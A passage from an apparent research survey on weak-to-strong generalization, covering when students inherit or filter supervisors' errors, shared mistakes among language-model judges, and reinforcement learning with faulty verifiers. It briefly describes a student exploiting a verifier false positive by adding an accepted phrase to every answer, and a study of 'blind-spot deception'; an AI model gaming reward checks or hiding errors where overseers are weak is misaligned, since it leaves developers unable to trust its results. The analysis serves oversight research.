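The student copies in full the part of the error inside S and filters out the rest. It also loses Qf, the part of the truth it cannot represent. It therefore outperforms its supervisor only if ‖Qe‖² is larger than ‖Qf‖².

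These equations explain the earlier example from Li and Cai, in which supervisors with the same squared error of 5 left a student with an error of 3 or 6. The supervisor's error consists of two perpendicular parts, which contribute 4 and 1 to the total. The student also has an error of 2 because it cannot represent all of the truth. Its total error is 2 + 1 = 3 if the larger part of the supervisor's error lies outside S, and 2 + 4 = 6 if that part lies inside.

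### Misfit and gain

If the student can represent the truth, Qf is zero and the student's gain over the supervisor is ‖Qe‖². The supervisor's and student's answers differ by (f + e) − (f + Pe) = Qe, so the gain equals the squared distance between them. This squared distance is the *misfit*, the error left after the student fits the supervisor's labels as well as it can. In the example, the misfit and the gain are both 0 for supervisor A and both 4 for supervisor B.

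*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves a broader version. The student's functions need only form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. The gain is then at least as large as the misfit. The proof treats the truth, the supervisor and the student as the corners of a triangle. The side from the student to the truth lies within the set, and no point on it is closer to the supervisor than the student is. The angle at the student's corner must therefore be at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

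The theorem holds however systematic the supervisor's mistakes are, but it assumes unlimited labels and a student that can represent the truth. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version without these two assumptions, in which the guarantee is weaker by an amount with two main terms. One scales as √ε, where ε is the distance from the truth to the closest function the student can represent. The other scales as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

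Measuring misfit requires no correct labels, so misfit seems useful for predicting how much a student will improve. In Charikar and colleagues' experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain closely matched the misfit. But a large gain does not imply a good student. A third supervisor that answers u + z + 3v has an error of 10 and a misfit of 9, and its student has an error of 1, which is worse than the student of supervisor B. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the supervisor with the smallest difference between error and misfit. This ranks the three supervisors correctly, but measuring a supervisor's error requires correct labels.

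### Identical unlabelled data, opposite results

Finding out whether the student can represent the truth also requires correct labels. Li and Cai show how much this matters with two supervisors, which answer 2u + z + v and −2u + z − v. The student again sees only u and z, so it learns 2u + z from the first supervisor. The table gives the squared errors for this supervisor and its student in two possible worlds.

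| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | u/2 + v | −u/2 − v |
| Supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Effect of training | Worse by 1 | Better by 3 |

The inputs, the supervisors' answers and the trained students are the same in both worlds, so no amount of unlabelled data can show whether training the student is worthwhile. The results are reversed for the second supervisor. The best mixture of the two supervisors weights the first by 5/8 in World 1 and 3/8 in World 2. Without correct labels, the safest choice is equal weights, which add 0.25 to the student's error in either world.

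The deer and horses posed the same problem for image classifiers, but here one can calculate exactly what information is missing. If g is the supervisor's answer and s the student's, the gain is

‖g‖² − ‖s‖² − 2 · average of f · (g − s)

The first two terms can be computed without correct labels, and for the first supervisor they are 6 and 5. The difference g − s is v. The average of f · v is 1 in World 1 and −1 in World 2, so the gain is −1 in World 1 and 3 in World 2. Deciding whether to train the student therefore requires estimating only one average, which is much easier than learning f.

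### How many clean labels settle the choice

If World 1 and World 2 are the only possibilities, one clean label is enough, because f · v is always positive in World 1 and always negative in World 2. In general, the number of labels needed grows with the square of σ/γ, where σ measures the noise in the clean labels and γ is the size of the gain or loss, so halving γ quadruples the number of labels.

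Judging many candidate supervisors at once does not always take many more clean labels than judging a few. In Li and Cai's simulations, when all the candidates depended on the same unknown average, 100 to 110 clean labels kept the chance of any wrong verdict at 10%, whether there were 2 candidates or 256. When each candidate depended on a different average, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for 2 candidates to 749 for 256.

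Supervisors' accuracy is a poor guide to the best way to mix them. The most accurate mixture of supervisors A and B from the first example weights A at 80% and B at 20%. Its squared error is 0.8, lower than either supervisor's, but a student trained on it inherits an error of 0.64, while a student trained on B alone has no error. Li and Cai prove that choosing weights by accuracy can multiply the student's avoidable error by an arbitrarily large factor, because this method gives little weight to supervisors whose large errors the student would have filtered out.

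With m supervisors and n clean labels, choosing imperfect weights adds an expected error roughly proportional to (m − 1)/n, regardless of how many features the student has. With five supervisors, only four numbers have to be estimated from the clean labels, whereas training the student on clean labels alone might mean estimating a thousand. Supervisors are therefore most useful when clean labels are scarce. Once there are enough clean labels to train a better student than the best mixture would, choosing among the supervisors has no further advantage.

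Randomly chosen clean labels can still miss mistakes on rare inputs, as with small groups of mislabelled images. Li and Cai tested their results only on synthetic data and leave open how often a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its value to a student in practice.

### Students that can represent every error

Adding features to a student never reduces ‖Pe‖², the error it inherits. If S contains every function, the student reproduces its supervisor exactly. Yet larger language models copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. The projection argument leaves out early stopping, penalties on large weights, limited data and pretraining, all of which can keep a student from learning errors it could represent.

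Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, study the effect of early stopping in two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training changes only the second. A student with many more random features than its supervisor copies the supervisor's mistakes if it trains to convergence, but can outperform it if training stops early. This happens because gradient descent learns some directions faster than others. Starting from zero, after time t it has learned a fraction

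1 − e^(−λt)

of the supervisor's answer along a direction in which the student's features have variance λ. Suppose the truth lies along a direction with λ = 1 and the supervisor's error along one with λ = 0.01. At t = 5, the student has learned 99% of the truth and 5% of the error. At t = 500, it has learned 99% of the error too.

A penalty on large weights can also correct a supervisor's error. Li and Cai give a one-number example in which the correct answer is 1 and the penalty makes the student learn half of its supervisor's answer. The student is then correct when the supervisor answers 2, but answers 0.5 when the supervisor is correct. In general, error divides cleanly into copied and filtered parts only for projections. With a penalty or early stopping, the student also shrinks the correct part of the supervisor's answers, and the supervisor's error can offset that shrinkage or add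 to it.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, work out when a student can outperform its supervisor in ridge regression, a linear method that penalises the sum of the squared weights. With d features, n labels and label noise of variance σ², the best penalty for the supervisor is σ²d/n, which is 0.25 for 500 features, 2,000 labels and a variance of 1. If the supervisor used a smaller penalty, it fitted some of the noise in its own labels, and a student with a suitable penalty can correct part of the resulting error. A student with more features than labels may need a penalty within a certain range, and sometimes no penalty works. If the supervisor's penalty was at or above the best value, a student using ordinary ridge regression cannot outperform it.

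A shortage of labels can have a similar effect even without a penalty or early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a supervisor and student with the same features and training rule. When the student has fewer labels than weights, many settings of its weights fit the labels perfectly, and the training rule picks the smallest. These weights are the projection of the supervisor's weights onto the space spanned by the student's training inputs, so the student cannot retain everything its supervisor learned. The student does better than the supervisor only when it has enough labels to avoid losing too much of the truth, but not so many that it takes on the supervisor's noise. That range depends on the noise and on how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next.

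Language models may behave in the same way. According to Zeinalpour and Najafi, Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found that adding more labels from the supervisor eventually drove the student's advantage towards zero, even when the student was much larger. This limit does not apply in every setting, however. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* combines random features with a ridge penalty and finds that training on a weak supervisor's labels can make test error fall at a faster rate. Zeinalpour and Najafi note that more labels generally help in that setting as long as the penalty is well tuned.

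### Why better features can mean less copying

Early stopping, penalties and scarce labels explain how a large student can avoid errors, but not why larger language models avoided more of them. Pretrained features explain this better, because larger models probably have features that match the task more closely.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) includes a film-review experiment that illustrates how a linear student's features affect which errors it inherits. The supervisor is a rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that assigns a weight to every word can reproduce this rule, including its mistakes, by giving weight only to those two words. Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on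 features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning of a text. The table covers only reviews that the rule labelled and gives the student's worst result in five runs.

| True class | Rule's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net correction on positive ones. Lang and colleagues explain such results by looking at each mislabelled review's neighbours, which in this experiment are its paraphrases. A negative review that contains "incredible" has many paraphrases without the word, or with "horrible" in its place. If the student tends to give paraphrases the same answer, copying the wrong label also makes it get correctly labelled neighbours wrong, which raises its loss.

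The *expansion* constant c measures how widely the correctly labelled reviews have neighbours among the mislabelled ones. If the student gives consistent, correct answers on a share s of the correctly labelled reviews, those reviews have neighbours among at least a share c · s of the mislabelled ones, and consistency makes the student right there too. The researchers estimated c at 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. With s at 90%, the student would be right on at least 76% of the mislabelled negative reviews and 45% of the mislabelled positive ones. The estimates of c may be too high, because c is a minimum that was computationally infeasible to find exactly, and the random search used instead may have missed it.

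Moniri and Hassani model the effect of pretraining more directly. They give the student one direction that its penalty hardly restrains, and write ζ for that direction's correlation with the truth. This reduces the student's error by an amount proportional to ζ², so a correlation of 0.9 gives 81% of the largest possible benefit and 0.5 gives 25%. If ζ is high enough, the student can outperform even a supervisor that used the best possible penalty.

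Larger models do not always have better features. Charikar and colleagues found that when training data were scarce, a less expressive model had the better representation and should be considered the strong one. Pretraining could presumably also do harm if the lightly penalised direction lay close to the supervisor's error instead of the truth, because the student would then learn the error easily.

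### What linear theory leaves out about fine-tuning

Nearly all of these results hold a network's features fixed, but fine-tuning usually changes them. This difference probably matters because, as Moniri and Hassani point out, Burns and colleagues found substantially larger gains from updating the features than from training only a linear layer on top.

Moniri and Hassani analyse one case in which features change. Their task combines an easy skill specific to the task with a hard skill that many tasks share, as when someone who can already reason learns to hold a conversation in a new language. The supervisor, a two-layer network, learns only the easy skill. The student already has the hard skill from pretraining. After one training step on the supervisor's labels, it has begun to learn the easy skill and still has the hard one. Further training on the same labels can make it forget the hard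 skill. The proof covers only the first step, so it doesn't show when to stop a longer run.

The known limits on a student's gain are also specific to the linear setting. Medvedev and colleagues prove that if a random-feature student starts from zero and the truth is scaled to have a mean square of 1, the student's squared error is at least three quarters of the square of its supervisor's squared error. A supervisor with a squared error of 0.1 therefore cannot produce such a student with a squared error below 0.0075. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which students achieve this quadratic improvement, and others under which they improve less or not at all. The limit does not cover students that start from a pretrained model, which may already encode much of the answer.

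It doesn't carry over to classification either, where a student only has to rank the correct class first. *Provable weak-to-strong generalization via benign overfitting* describes a model in which a student can learn to classify correctly from labels that are barely better than guesses, much as the image classifiers did on MNIST.

Perhaps the most serious omission is that none of these theorems gives the rate at which a student might learn to imitate errors that it can't represent when training starts. In a linear model, these errors stay outside S however long training lasts. But a network that updates all its weights can develop new features whenever they lower the loss, including features that predict its supervisor's mistakes. It may therefore learn to imitate errors that it filtered out early in training.

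## Supervisors and students that make the same mistakes

The high agreement Burns and colleagues found between students and supervisors includes mistakes the students would have made anyway. Language models train on much the same text, so a student and its supervisor may make the same mistake even before the student is trained on the supervisor's labels. Those labels then reinforce the mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) helps separate these mistakes from copied ones by measuring how similar the two models are before that training.

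### Overlap in mistakes, adjusted for accuracy

Agreement is a poor measure of similarity because accurate models agree often, whatever their mistakes. If two models each get 95% of yes-or-no questions right and err independently, they give the same answer on 90.5% of them. Goel and colleagues' measure, *Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement* (CAPA), counts only agreement beyond this level. For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ on yes-or-no questions, the agreement expected from accuracy alone is

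E = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

If A is the observed agreement, then

CAPA = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Independent models score 0, models with identical answers score 1, and models that share fewer mistakes than chance would produce score below 0.

| Accuracy of each model | Both wrong | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 60% | 68% | −0.25 |
| 80% | 4% | 68% | 68% | 0 |
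| 80% | 12% | 84% | 68% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 20% | 100% | 68% | 1 |
| 95% | 0.25% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 0 |

The full version uses the models' probabilities. Observed agreement becomes the chance that the models would agree if each sampled its answer, and accuracy becomes the average probability a model gives to the correct answer. When a question has several wrong options, choosing different ones counts as disagreement. In one of the paper's examples, the first model gives "A" a probability of 90% on the first question and 80% on the second, while the second model gives it 70% and 60%. "A" is correct only on the first question. The models' top answers match on both questions, so the simple version gives a CAPA of 1. With probabilities, observed agreement is 0.61, expected agreement is 0.505, and CAPA is 0.21.

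A drawback of using probabilities is that CAPA also rises with the models' confidence. Two identical models that always assign 60% probability to their preferred answer, and are right 60% of the time, score only 0.04.

### What similarity predicts about training

Goel and colleagues then used the confidence loss to train students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisors of 1 to 3 billion. They paired each of four supervisors with each of three students and tested the 12 pairs on 15 of Burns and colleagues' language tasks. They measured each student's gain from its own starting accuracy, not from the supervisor's.

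The gain was larger where the two models had been less similar before training (correlation −0.85). The correlation weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, so similarity adds some information, but much less than it first appears to. Similarity also varied mostly between tasks and little between pairs of models on the same task. The result is therefore better evidence about which tasks benefit from weak supervision than about which supervisor to choose.

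Dissimilarity helps only if the supervisor is more accurate than chance. A supervisor that guesses at random would have a CAPA near 0 with any student and teach it nothing. Goel and colleagues dropped three further supervisors from the analysis because they were less accurate than the students on some tasks and made the students worse.

On average, the students started at 75.1% accuracy and reached 82.5%, while their supervisors scored 79.2%. The same students trained on correct labels reached 86.3%, so the PGR is about 46%. The next table divides the test questions by whether the supervisor got them right and whether the student trained on correct labels did. The shares are approximate because they are calculated from the average accuracies.

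| Supervisor | Student trained on correct labels | Share of questions | Accuracy of student trained on weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76% | 97% |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | 72% |
| Right | Wrong | 3% | 42% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11% | 12% |

The weakly supervised student got some questions right that its supervisor got wrong but the student trained on correct labels got right. It must have drawn mainly on knowledge its supervisor lacked to answer these, and they account for about 7 points of its accuracy. Another 1 point or so comes from questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on correct labels got wrong, where the weakly supervised student probably learned the answer from its supervisor's labels. Some of these answers are luck, since training on a different random half of the data changes around 10% of a model's answers.

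The table also bears on the dispute about how many of a student's errors come from its supervisor. The student repeated the supervisor's wrong answer on about 12% of all questions. More than three quarters of those were questions that the same model also got wrong when trained on correct labels instead. This supports the objection that not every shared error is copied. However, the student did copy more on the questions it trained on. When the supervisor was wrong but the model trained on correct labels was right, the student gave the supervisor's answer on 44% of training questions and 28% of new ones.

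Shared mistakes also affect supervisors that grade answers, because a judge that makes the same mistake as a model can mark the wrong answer correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 others without access to the correct ones. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions. Across all the judges, models more similar to the judge received higher marks after controlling for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65.

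### Confident mistakes where the supervisor is unsure

Low similarity does not guarantee a good student, because the student may make new mistakes that its supervisor cannot correct. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) looked for questions on which the student is confidently wrong and the supervisor has no clear preference. The study took 15,000 pairs of responses from each of two datasets, in which people had marked the better or safer response, and split each set of pairs into three equal parts. The supervisor, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, learned from the human labels on the first part and relabelled the second. The student, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, learned from those new labels, and the third part was used for testing.

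They trained each model either by fine-tuning on the preferred responses or by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for responses that a reward model rates highly. A model's confidence in the human-preferred response is

C = σ(average log-probability of the preferred response − average log-probability of the other)

where σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and the averages are per token (a word or part of a word). The student is confidently wrong if its C is below 0.25, and the supervisor is unsure if its C is between 0.25 and 0.75. The table gives shares of the student's errors. The columns headed "also wrong" cover cases where the supervisor's C was below 0.25 too, calculated from two measures in the paper.

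| Supervisor's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF, supervisor unsure | PKU-SafeRLHF, also wrong | HH-RLHF, supervisor unsure | HH-RLHF, also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.5% | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement | 1.9% | 2.6% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Reinforcement | Fine-tuning | 0.6% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 9.2% |
| Reinforcement | Reinforcement | 45.7% | 2.9% | 7.3% | 22.7% |

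When both models used reinforcement learning, the student's confident errors on PKU-SafeRLHF were almost all on examples where the supervisor was unsure. On HH-RLHF, about three quarters of the student's confident errors were on examples where the supervisor was also confidently wrong. So the same training procedure can produce mostly new mistakes on one dataset and mostly shared mistakes on another.

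Osooli and colleagues call the first kind "blind-spot deception", though they say it does not prove intent. They found that it rose with the variance of the student's confidence, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the eight settings, or 0.89 when the most extreme setting is excluded. Its correlation with the covariance between the two models' confidence was weaker, at 0.60.

These correlations are weak evidence for an early-warning signal. They come from only eight settings, and a wider spread of confidence puts more answers below 0.25 almost by definition. The students also favoured the wrong response on 47% to 56% of the test pairs, which is close to chance, so by this measure they had learned very little about what people prefer.

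### Why more supervisors do not remove a shared mistake

Taking the majority answer from several unreliable supervisors can correct errors they make independently, but not errors they all share. If five raters are each 70% accurate on yes-or-no questions and err independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. Now suppose all five are wrong on the same 20% of questions and each is 87.5% accurate on the rest. Each rater is still 70% accurate overall, but the majority is right on at most 80% of questions.

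| Number of raters | Majority accuracy with independent errors | Majority accuracy with a shared 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |

A student with enough labels from one of these raters can do as well as the whole crowd. An ideal top-1 student scores 80% if it can recognise the questions on which the raters share a mistake, and 100% if it can't. More raters reduce the number of labels the student needs, but don't change which mistakes it inherits.

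For linear students, only the part of a supervisor's error that the student can represent matters, and Li and Cai work out when adding another supervisor reduces it. Suppose the best mixture of the existing supervisors passes on an error z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Adding a supervisor that passes on z plus some unrelated error doesn't help, however small the unrelated part is. A supervisor that passes on z/2 + 2y, where y is also +1 or −1 with equal probability and is independent of z, has a squared error of 4.25, compared with 1 for the mixture. Yet giving it 12% of the weight lowers the student's squared error from 1 to 0.94, because it passes on only half of z.

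Comparing the supervisors' answers does not reveal their common mistake either. If every supervisor is off by the same amount, the differences between their answers are the same as if that error were zero. Li and Cai show that this common error can still change which mixture is best for the student.

### Nine judges and two votes

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic reward checks, reports that the votes of nine frontier language-model judges count for about as much as two independent votes. The estimate comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli treated the majority label from 100 people as the correct answer.

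Let φ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same questions. The effective number of votes from k judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli measured a correlation of φ = 0.391, so nine judges count as 9/4.13 = 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would count as only 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes. The five raters with a shared 20% of mistakes have a φ of 0.58 and count as 1.5 votes.

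The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the questions, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A simulation predicted 94% for judges who had the same error patterns but voted independently. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though identifying the best judge requires correct labels. Weighting the votes by accuracy or estimated reliability closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulation. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number of effective votes to 1.94.

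People seem more independent. Ten human labels per question were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three datasets. These figures probably overstate their independence, because Kohli drew the labels from a common pool, which hides any habits particular annotators share, and because human labels also defined the correct answers.

### Whether better models share more mistakes

Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the models in its group that came from other developers. The mistakes of more accurate models were more similar, and the trend was steeper among models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

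Part of this could come from the instruction-tuned models' overconfidence, since CAPA rises when models become surer of their answers. But Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other similarity measures. Similar fine-tuning data may also contribute. A different architecture did not reliably make models less alike. One instruction-tuned Mamba model, however, had a CAPA of only about 0.06 with two models from other developers, compared with 0.16 to 0.17 for a standard model from the same family.

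Kohli's 2026 data confirm that models from different developers make many of the same errors, but they give little support for the trend. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the number of effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93, which Kohli attributes to the best judges failing on the same hard items. However, this removed only two of the nine models, and one of them, Llama 4 Scout, contributed the most independence of any judge. Neither of the two most accurate judges is in any of the three most correlated pairs. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the study cannot show whether newer ones have become more alike.

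### Shared mistakes or shared difficulty

Models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Suppose two models get every question right in the easy half of a test and 60% right in the hard half, and err independently within each half. Both are 80% accurate overall, but they are wrong together on 8% of questions, instead of the 4% expected if their errors were independent across the whole test. This gives a CAPA of 0.25 even though they share no misconception. Voting would still help, because the right answer is still the more common one on every hard question.

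Goel and colleagues checked this by grouping questions according to how many models got them right. Similarity was nearly constant across the groups and slightly higher for the hardest questions. The check is somewhat circular, because a mistake that many models share makes a question count as hard.

Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about a question. This avoids the circularity, but questions that are clear to people may still be hard for models. Difficulty measured this way explained 6.8% of the gap between the panel and independent judges when it was divided into three levels. Ten levels explained more, but 66% to 87% of the gap remained on every dataset. Gupta and Joshi also say that shared difficulty may partly explain why a checker's errors on eight answers to one question had a correlation of 0.53.

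All nine judges gave the same wrong answer on about 29 of the 1,000 questions, which difficulty alone cannot easily explain. If they had guessed at random among the three options on every question, this would have happened on an average of 0.1 questions. The human majority may have been narrow on some of the 29, so the judges' answer could be defensible. But on a separate set of 1,000 comparisons between responses, where the correct answers did not come from a vote, the same nine judges still counted as only 1.99 votes.

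## Reinforcement learning with faulty reward checks

In most of the experiments so far, the student learned from answers that its supervisor chose. In reinforcement learning, the student writes the answers itself, and the supervisor only decides which ones to reward. For mathematics and programming, the supervisor is often a *verifier*, a program or model that accepts or rejects each answer. It might compare the student's final number with an answer key, or run the student's code on tests. This approach is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, and Gupta and Joshi report that most open reasoning models now rely on it.

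For each question, the student writes a group of answers, and the verifier gives each one a reward r of 1 or 0. In GRPO, a widely used training method, every answer then gets a *group-relative advantage*:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If the verifier accepts one answer out of four, that answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. If it accepts all four or none, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the question.

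### Errors that the student can seek out

A verifier makes a *false positive* when it accepts a wrong answer and a *false negative* when it rejects a correct one. Suppose its only fault is that it accepts any answer containing a certain phrase, and the student uses that phrase in one answer in a thousand. The verifier is then right at least 99.9% of the time. With fixed labels, a student that learned every wrong label on a thousandth of the inputs would lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. In reinforcement learning, however, how often the phrase appears depends on the student. If the student learns to put the phrase in every answer, the verifier accepts all of its answers, right or wrong.

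A false positive is *exploitable* if the student can learn to produce it on purpose. A student trained on yes-or-no labels can have at most about twice its supervisor's error rate, but this limit doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the verifier's error rate depends on what the student writes. A student that always writes a phrase the verifier accepts earns an average reward of 1, the same as a student that solves every problem.

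### How random errors weaken the signal

If the verifier's mistakes are random, the student has nothing to seek out. Let a be the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate, and suppose that an error depends on nothing except whether the answer is correct. Wrong answers then earn a on average and correct answers earn 1 − b. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, wrong answers earn 0.1, correct answers earn 0.8, and J is 0.7.

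The advantage compares answers with one another, so it depends on this difference and not on the general level of reward. Suppose half of the student's answers are correct. With a perfect verifier, correct answers earn 0.5 more than the mean and wrong answers earn 0.5 less. With the faulty one, the mean is 0.45, and correct answers earn 0.35 more than that on average, while wrong answers earn 0.35 less. The average gradient is therefore 70% as large and has the same direction. Errors in individual rewards cancel over many answers, much as the gradients from random labels do in image classifiers. If both error rates equal r, then J is 1 − 2r, the same factor by which symmetric noise shrinks the signal in yes-or-no labels.

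Dividing by the standard deviation changes the result when correct answers are rare. If 2% of answers are correct, the same verifier gives 86% of its rewards to wrong answers. In a large group, the difference in normalised reward between correct and wrong answers is 31% of what a perfect verifier would produce.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues) models training as a competition between different ways of reasoning. In the model, a positive J slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. At J = 0 the student drifts, and below zero it unlearns what it knew. The paper's experiments on code generation broadly agree with the model, according to Gupta and Joshi, but J alone did not determine the result. The student scored 20.8 with accurate rewards, while with J at 0.3 it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

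One possible reason is that a student this weak produces far more wrong answers than correct ones. If 20% of its answers are correct, a verifier with 60% false positives and 10% false negatives gives the wrong reward half the time. With the two rates swapped, J is the same but only 20% of the rewards are wrong.

The prediction that the student eventually catches up also assumes unlimited training without a *KL penalty*, which developers often add to keep the student close to its starting point. With the penalty, the student's performance settles at a level that depends on J, so longer training may not make up for the faulty checks.

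### Tests with randomly flipped rewards

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 57,000 mathematics problems. For a random subset of the problems, they reversed the reward for every answer. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.9% with accurate rewards and 72.0% when they reversed the rewards for 40% of the problems. Training failed when they reversed the rewards for 50%, where J is zero.

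The result strongly supports the theory, because reversing 40% of the rewards leaves a J of only 0.2. However, Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when 30% of the problems had reversed rewards, even though J was higher, at 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to weaker reasoning ability, since Llama also did worse with accurate rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise finds that models tolerate faulty rewards mainly on tasks they are already good at.

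Another experiment by Lv and colleagues suggests that much of Qwen's improvement did not depend on the verifier's information. They rewarded the student for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "first, I need to", without checking its answers. Accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, before falling as the student's reasoning became so long that it ran out of space to answer. If the student can reach 70% without any answer checking, then reaching 72% with 40% of rewards reversed is weaker evidence that random errors cancel.

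Other work on Qwen models supports this caution. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Some of the gain may come from memory, because the Qwen model could complete 55% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each problem's text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 4%. Researchers still disagree about the explanation, which matters for the whole field because 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey use a Qwen model.

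The effect of errors also depends on whether they affect whole groups or single answers. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) flipped rewards in a programming task. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best score within 2 points of the score with accurate rewards, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) gives somewhat more favourable figures for the same work, with a loss of less than one point at up to 20% noise.

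Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite. They reversed the rewards for whole problems because they thought errors in single rewards would only slow training. The group-relative advantage may explain Plesner and colleagues' result. When all eight answers to a question are wrong, reversing the whole group makes all eight rewards 1, so every advantage stays at zero. Flipping just one reward gives that wrong answer an advantage of 2.6 and the other answers negative advantages, on a question that would otherwise have had no effect on training.

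How much random errors hurt performance also varies with the training setup. In another experiment in the survey, which used a fixed training length and a KL penalty, random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

### Wrong answers in the key

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the claim that this kind of training tolerates bad data. They object that randomly reversing rewards is a poor model of the errors that occur in practice, which usually come from the answer key rather than the program that compares answers. A wrong answer in the key causes the same error every time the question comes up.

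Earlier researchers had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answer keys made from its own wrong answers and reported surprisingly small drops in score. Zhu and Kang checked those keys with stronger models and by hand, and found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Removing them left 12,769 problems, all with wrong keys. A model trained on these scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two other sets of competition problems. When only 10% of the keys were wrong, the average drop was 1.5 points.

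These results do not fit J well. The student trained with only wrong keys ended with higher single-attempt accuracy than it started with. It should have collapsed, because J is negative when the verifier rejects all correct answers and accepts some wrong ones. The student did no better than one rewarded only for putting its final answer in the required format, so it probably learned little from the wrong keys except the format. Given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

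The harm from a wrong key depends on whether the student would ever give that answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong key active if the student can produce it and inactive if it cannot. An inactive key gives every answer zero reward, so the student learns nothing from the question. Training on an active key reinforces the wrong answer. When wrong keys are taken from the student's own mistakes, the student produces them often, and Zhu and Kang's student earned 149% more reward from such keys than from correct ones.

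Keys that the student seldom matches can still do harm. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as keys, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below its level before training. The student wrote 16 answers per question. When only one of them matches the key, that answer has an advantage of 3.9, so training may have strongly reinforced guesses that matched by chance.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which each wrong key was the student's most common wrong answer in 96 attempts. Qwen models still improved on new problems when nearly all the keys were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards during training but did worse on new problems, which suggests they were learning the wrong answers.

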